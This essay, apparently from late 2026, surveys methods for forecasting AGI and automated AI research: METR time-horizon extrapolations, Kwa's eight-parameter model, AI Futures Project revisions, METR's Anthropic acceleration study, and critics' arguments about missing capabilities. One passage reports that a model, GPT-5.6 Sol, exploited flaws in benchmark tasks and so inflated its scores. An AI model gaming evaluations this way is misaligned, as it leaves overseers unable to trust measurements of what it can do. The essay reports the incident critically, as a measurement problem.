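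Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, but only 130.8 days, a little over four months, since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

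If the trend continues, the date at which AI reaches a longer horizon follows from a short formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour working month is an increase by a factor of 4.2, or 2.1 doublings. The dates below are projected from 20 November 2026, using both the latest doubling time and the original seven months.

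| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

The data don't show which row corresponds to AGI. Someone who thinks a month-long task already involves everything a job requires will expect AGI in 2027 or 2028, while someone who thinks AI must be able to build up expertise over a career will expect it in the 2030s.

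The projected date also depends on the required success rate. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group, thought it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. In spring 2026, METR measured a task length of 3.1 hours at that success rate for the Mythos preview. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of work, would take 5.8 doublings, or 21 months at the latest rate. That would be early 2028, so the outcome Greenblatt considered unlikely is now roughly on trend. He has also revised his view, and in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he expected progress in 2026 to be a good deal faster than in 2025.

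#### If the trend bends

The table assumes a constant doubling time. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach the working-year target in 16 months instead of 20. The horizon would be infinite after 36 months, because infinitely many of these ever-shorter doublings fit into that time. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, AI would reach the career-length target in about five and a half years instead of three and a quarter.

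A slight bend in a trend hardly affects next year's forecast but can largely determine a distant one. Kwa found that changing the AI Futures Project model's assumption about this bend could move its date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Epoch AI tested whether AI progress has accelerated by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models seem to have caused. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted best. That looks more like a single increase in pace than continuous acceleration, though another new method could cause another break.

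#### What the tasks leave out

METR is running short of tasks that are hard enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

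Cheating can also distort the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours counting those attempts as failures, 71 hours excluding them, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes, and considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, so the scoring rule alone could move a projected date by 16 months.

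Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which is the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves most. METR added tasks that call for judgement in its November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of a week on checkable software work may therefore have a much shorter one on choosing what to research, and nobody has a trend line for that yet.

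### Biological anchors

An older approach estimates when someone could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, did this in 2020, using biology to guess how much computation the training would take.

Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which is about 10^24 operations if the brain performs about 10^15 a second. Her highest was evolution, with about 10^41 operations for all the nervous systems in the history of animal life. She weighted these and the anchors in between to produce a probability distribution over the computation required. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. Her forecast was the date when companies could afford the required computation. Her median was about 2050,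 and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Her projections of prices and spending turned out close to reality. Her biggest error was assuming, mainly from one study of an image-recognition system, that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement nearer 200% a year. Over five years, the same hardware would become about four times as effective at the first rate and 243 times as effective at the second. She also ignored the possibility that companies would let training runs last longer.

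Most of the debate at the time was about the anchors, because they differ by a factor of 10^17. But someone who had picked the right anchor would still have got the date wrong by assuming slow algorithmic progress. Cotra's model also did not include AI that itself improves algorithms, which is the main subject of later models.

### METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the time horizon paper, built a model of AI that automates AI research. He describes it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of two equations:

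dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, meaning how much more the same computing power can do with better algorithms. L is the amount of human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

The first equation gives the speed at which software improves. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so the work goes twice as fast if AI can do half of the tasks, and 100 times as fast if it can do 99% of them. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power increase research output. The last term represents improvements becoming harder to find as software gets better, and a larger β makes this effect stronger.

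The second equation determines how much AI can automate, expressed as a share f between 0 and 1. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The function σ converts effective compute into f along an S-shaped curve, which passes one-half when effective compute reaches E. The parameter v sets the curve's steepness. In the first equation, a higher f speeds up software progress, which then raises f again.

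Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". He drew them at random from these ranges and ran the model many times.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Improvement in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of AI research tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | 4.5 to 67 times as much |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
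| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty of further software improvement, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, described as "late" in his summary and "mid" in his list of observations. A rough calculation gives a slightly earlier date. If AI can do half the tasks in January 2026, and going from 50% to 73% takes 20 times as much effective compute, then on the S-shaped curve going from 50% to 99% takes about a million times as much. Software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches a million times its starting level in 5.4 years, around mid-2031. Kwa's date is later partly because many of his simulations start below 50% and computing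 power grows more slowly after 2029.

Three of Kwa's assumptions make the predicted date later: AI never automates all the work, the time horizon never accelerates on its own, and faster work on one task cannot make up for slow work on another. Even so, most simulations had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The date depended most on β and on how much effective compute each step of automation takes. Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He could not test his model against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

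### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's model has the same feedback loop but 33 parameters. It treats coding separately from research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In the simulation, AI takes over more and more coding until it becomes an automated coder, which means a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Faster coding speeds up research, and AI's research taste also improves. AI eventually becomes a superhuman AI researcher, and later top-expert-dominating AI, the group's version of AGI.

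To turn this into dates, the modellers have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. At first they used the time horizon, which the AI Futures Project once called the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

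#### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

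Each of the three numbers is disputable. An uplift of 1.2 today, the upper figure from a METR experiment earlier in the year, would delay the automated coder by a year, to May 2029. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring it forward to November 2027. In those surveys, uplift was 1.25 with one model and 4 with another that staff began using months later. The 1.25 figure came from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two groups surveyed may not be comparable.

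The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The modellers extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company with an automated coder to earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how many chips a company devotes to customers, as well as on capability.

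The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

#### From 2032 to 2027

Lifland and Brendan Halstead both adjusted the model's output to make their own forecasts. In August Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, partly because a similar correction to an earlier model had worked well. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

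| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | – | 2029 | – |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
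| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | – | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | – | 2027 | – |

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder had been 2030, but he now expected a more advanced system, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

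Some of the movement since December came from a changed assumption rather than new evidence. In August the group decided to assume in its forecasts that development would go as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Some members had already been assuming this, but their published materials implied the opposite. Someone who expects regulation or a voluntary pause would need later dates than those in the table.

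### Progress inside Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was a METR study of Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

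METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases the public part of its case on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to about twice the historical rate and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The historical rate was already high, since Epoch AI dates an earlier near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024.

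METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from the rounded figure of 2 and assuming the causes multiply gives nearly the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 in their November update and calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

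Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration, which means AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### Why 1.7 is a large number

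Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough calculation for a doubling. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Cotra begins with the two sources of growth in effective compute, larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half the growth and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they used to account for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

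Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months keeping up that pace takes even more labour. She estimates about 10 times as much, with a lot of uncertainty.

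An uplift of 10 in this sense is greater than the gain from a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

#### How the surprise changed the forecast

In August, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the model had given less than a 4% chance (fewer than 400 in 10,000 simulations) that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

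In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, leaving little to automate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date moved later when the modellers also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the growth in most of the surviving simulations.

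Most of the simpler forecasting methods extend a trend without including any further feedback, such as AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson's toy model instead assumes that software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress.

| Method | Event | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Affordable transformative AI | About 2050 | Cotra's original report |
| Eight-parameter model, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 | METR |
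| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Half of year-long software tasks | July 2028 | Calculated above |
| Coding uplift, August 2026 | Automated coder | May 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
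| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | Superhuman AI researcher | July or December 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Trend in research taste | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Davidson's toy model | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

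The five dates in 2027 are not independent, because most of them depend on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's internal figures or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. An error in one of these could move several dates at once. None of the rows forecasts AGI in the broad sense, and whether AI that excels at AI research would soon master everything else is a separate question.

### How far to trust the 2027 dates

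When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the world may be in an unusual state, or the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues suspect that their model was wrong and list several possible reasons, without reaching strong conclusions. The filtered date of February 2027 therefore comes from the most extreme simulations of a model that they doubt.

The reliability of METR's estimate matters just as much. Suppose that before reading METR's report, a forecaster gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report should raise the forecaster's estimate to 25%. If METR would report a speed-up that wasn't real only 1% of the time, the estimate should rise to 77%.

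Outsiders have little basis for choosing between 10% and 1%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's staff say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. They gave a range and described what is missing, which is far more than an executive provides by naming only a date, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of the most important evidence.

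#### One company's index

The published evidence is consistent with a smaller speed-up. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how its staff analysed the data. When they included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4-fold. They suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.3-fold, which is close to what some forecasters already expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

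The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump that came from training a larger model would not recur every few months. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the most sceptical reading, in which a jump alone explains the data. dprkay's combination of a jump and faster progress remains possible.

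AI capability also has no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 160 on the index may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 160 to 170, so "twice as fast" partly depends on how Epoch AI and Anthropic built the scale.

Relying on one company is a smaller problem for the forecast than for the trend, because only one laboratory needs to build the first superhuman AI researcher. But Anthropic may have had an unusually good year, and a forecaster who picks the fastest company after seeing the results will tend to overestimate its speed next year.

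#### Self-reported uplift

Staff at Anthropic report an uplift of 12, which seems to support Cotra's calculation, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. People use AI for many things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, which raises speed more than value. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, and judged that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk.

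Counting output has a similar problem. In July, METR (2026) published a calculation based on an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's researchers produced. If coding used to take half their time, one standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it, and other METR staff disagreed with the conclusion.

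Experiments avoid some of these problems. The METR experiment earlier in 2026 found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks these are too low because developers who rely heavily on AI were less willing to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single task and had no group working without AI. It shows that newer models help researchers more, but falls far short of confirming an uplift of 10 or 12.

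#### Computing power and experiments

Even a large uplift may not speed up progress much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. METR's staff saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of this question.

The speedup depends heavily on how strongly research speed responds to labour. Suppose Anthropic's staff are right about the uplift of 12 and algorithms used to supply half of all progress. If research speed rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast and overall progress is 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labour is about 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the same uplift makes algorithms improve only 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast.

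Part of this difference comes from how Kwa and Cotra define labour. Kwa includes extra workers who get in each other's way, while Cotra imagines the same workers thinking faster. AI agents provide some of both, and nobody outside the AI laboratories has measured how much of each.

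## Testing the argument that no major breakthrough is needed

The forecasting models that predict a superhuman AI researcher or near-total automation of AI research between 2027 and 2032 mostly treat progress as continuous. In them, effective compute keeps rising until AI can do nearly all the work. Critics reply that language models lack something AGI requires, and that more compute, more data and better engineering of known methods won't supply it. If they are right, AGI needs a breakthrough, and we can't predict its date by extrapolating trends.

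The argument that AGI needs no breakthrough has four premises:

1. Language models have improved regularly as developers gave them more computing power, data and training.
2. Developers can keep increasing all of these for some years.
3. Models can already do a little of everything AGI requires, so the remaining gaps are matters of degree.
4. Known methods can close those gaps, or AI that does research will find methods that can.

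The "or" in the last premise joins two different claims. Altman made the bolder one, about known methods, when he wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. A year later, he thought breakthroughs were still needed. Kokotajlo makes the other claim, which relies on AI doing the research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that limitations such as models' need for huge amounts of data "will melt away relatively quickly" after AI automates AI research. On that view, AGI may need several breakthroughs, but people don't have to make them.

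### What scaling laws predict

The best evidence of regular improvement comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average penalty per token on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the penalty that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable.

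For the group's own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a penalty of 1.94. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the penalty to 1.81. The probability the model typically gives to the correct token then rises from 14% to 16%, and under the formula no model could exceed about 18%.

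Nobody can work out from the formula what a model with a penalty of 1.81 can do that a model with a penalty of 1.94 can't. An ability can also appear abruptly while the penalty falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task 8% of the time, but at 99% per step it will finish 61% of the time. Scaling laws support a forecast that a larger model will predict text better, but the belief that it will also gain the abilities AGI requires rests on past cases where a lower penalty brought new abilities.

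Computing power can probably keep growing for a while. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Kwa assumes until 2029, a 100-fold increase takes almost five years. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic get about a third of the AI computing power coming online this year. They could at most triple that share, and after that their computing power could grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

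Data is harder to increase because developers have already used much of the good text on the internet, but they have found ways to improve what they have. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment Patel funded with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement came from better filtering and model-generated text. These are refinements of known methods, so they support the argument that AGI needs no breakthrough, even though they aren't scaling in the simple sense of making everything bigger.

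### What language models still lack

New employees are often of little use in their first month but very useful after a year, because they have learned from hundreds of small corrections. A language model's parameters stay fixed as it works, so after 200 days in a job it retains only the lessons that fit in its notes. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel called this lack of continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Longer inputs and better notes help, but they are a poor substitute for learning through practice.

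Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a related objection. He doesn't think language models are an example of what his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes, though supporters of scaling often quote it. The essay argues that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Language models learn mainly by imitating what people have written, whereas Sutton thinks intelligence comes from acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Reinforcement learning on language models partly meets his objection, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but this learning stops when training ends.

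Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, thinks the field has moved from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they need far more examples to learn something and apply it less well to new cases. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by age 13, while a large model trains on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many.

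Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion, even though in his comparison the child takes in more data than the model. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as all the text a large model reads. He concludes that models need to learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. The two comparisons are compatible, since a child may need so few words because it already understands what many of them refer to. But most of the visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

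Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules, as in algebra or a computer program. Many academic AI researchers share this view. But a model already uses symbols when it writes a program, runs it and reads the result, or when it checks its mathematics with a proof checker. It is hard to say whether such systems are evidence against Marcus's view or examples of what he recommends.

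LeCun has also argued that small errors accumulate, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. This follows if no mistake can be undone, as in the 50-step example above. Agents can now notice failed steps and try again, which is one reason they can finish tasks that take people a week. His argument still applies when the agent gets no sign of its mistake, such as when it sends a customer the wrong price.

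Physical skill matters only under definitions of AGI that include it, as the Metaculus question does. The robotics panel for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argued that text leaves out knowledge people take for granted, and that a machine can get it only by interacting with the world. It also saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines with human-level physical skill, and thought researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks.

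### What the AAAI survey asked

The robotics panel's chapter is part of a report better known for its survey of 475 people, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of those surveyed worked in academia, and over 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

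Journalists reported the result as a judgement on a particular technology. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The original question covers every current approach, but unlike the headline, it asks only about scaling them up. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 from a language model with one new learning method could have answered "very unlikely". So could Sutskever, even though he expects AI that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years.

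The number of people behind the 76% is also uncertain. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robotics. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype from a panel led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 36% chose its questions and warns that these people selected themselves. If the AGI questions also attracted about a third of the sample, the 76% represents about 120 of 160 people. Random error would then be about seven points either way, too little to threaten the majority. Self-selection could shift the figure more, in either direction.

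"Unlikely" could also mean 5% to one researcher and 30% to another, and a 30% chance that existing methods lead to AGI would be a startling forecast. Some critics of scaling make no claim about dates. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, called the investment in scaling "misplaced" because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand how the systems work.

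Most of the academics who answered the survey, published in March 2025, doubted that scaling alone would be enough to reach AGI. Reasoning models were a few months old at the time, and the survey does not support any particular date for AGI.

### Testing the objections against 2026

The critics' case has held up worst in mathematics. AI has solved nearly all of FrontierMath, and an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations for fluid flow. The model could not have copied that solution from its training data. Language models can therefore do more than recombine known answers, at least on problems where a computer or an expert can check the result.

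GPT-6 Astra's high score on the unfamiliar problems of ARC-AGI-3 is more directly relevant to Sutskever's objection. But the problems are short, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could learn a profession over a year.

Reliability has improved less than the best scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, basing them on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, they averaged 86%. The lower figure matters more to an employer who gives a model the same routine task a thousand times a day.

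Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the remaining mistakes on that exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, found similar weaknesses. On 62% of its counting questions, every model got the answer wrong. The best scores were 45% on recognising text in images and 50% on visual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but did worse than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

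When models from different companies fail on the same questions, the cause is probably something they share. Their method may be unable to represent what people see, in which case LeCun is right. Or the companies may all have trained mainly on mathematics and code because those are easier to grade and sell. If more training on images greatly improved counting, that would favour the training explanation, while another two years of failure would favour LeCun's.

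#### Can AI judge which experiments to run?

If AI is to find the missing methods itself, it needs research judgement as well as technical skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that judgement. A model received an AI research problem and described experiments, which a separate coding agent ran on a single chip. The model read the results and chose what to try next until it had used 40 hours of chip time. Across eight problems, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

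Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score with less than half the chip time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

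Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the models had produced new ideas by having another model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the published literature. Some solutions followed a standard recipe, some combined published components, and some changed a component. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs.

This isn't strong evidence that AI can't make breakthroughs, because the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent a new method. The test shows that AI can match experts at ordinary research, but not whether it would match them at research that leads to breakthroughs.

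The experiments were also more convenient than real research, because someone else had chosen the problem and a score came back within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, though four problems are too few to be sure the drop is real. Models were also worse than the strongest human experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

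Some of the most valuable methods also look unimpressive in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantages appear only at large scale, so a million AI researchers with one chip each could try it and reject it.

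### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel is a useful test case because he used to make the critics' argument. In 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and until this autumn he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

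Patel still thinks today's models have serious gaps, but he has changed his mind about who will close them. He points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and this year one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because it also consists largely of well-defined problems with results that a computer can check.

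The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so they value a new concept more than a list of a thousand proved conjectures. An AI laboratory mostly wants methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why they work, so persistently searching through combinations of known ideas would be very valuable there.

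The argument is weakest on what the search should aim for. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that turning a vague goal into a measurement that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measurements already exist, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, which scaling laws forecast, and how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that advances usually spread beyond the problem they were meant for. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and first trained reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

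Patel's reply works better for some gaps than for others. A model could get steadily better at predicting text and still learn nothing from a year in a job, so the penalty on unseen text is a poor guide to continual learning. The video game test comes closer to measuring what is missing. Reasoning skill did spread beyond mathematics, but slowly enough to disappoint many forecasters in 2025. Patel's argument makes it plausible that AI will soon find many improvements, but it gives less reason to think that the ones AGI needs will be among the early ones.

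Mowshowitz, who follows the same evidence closely, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

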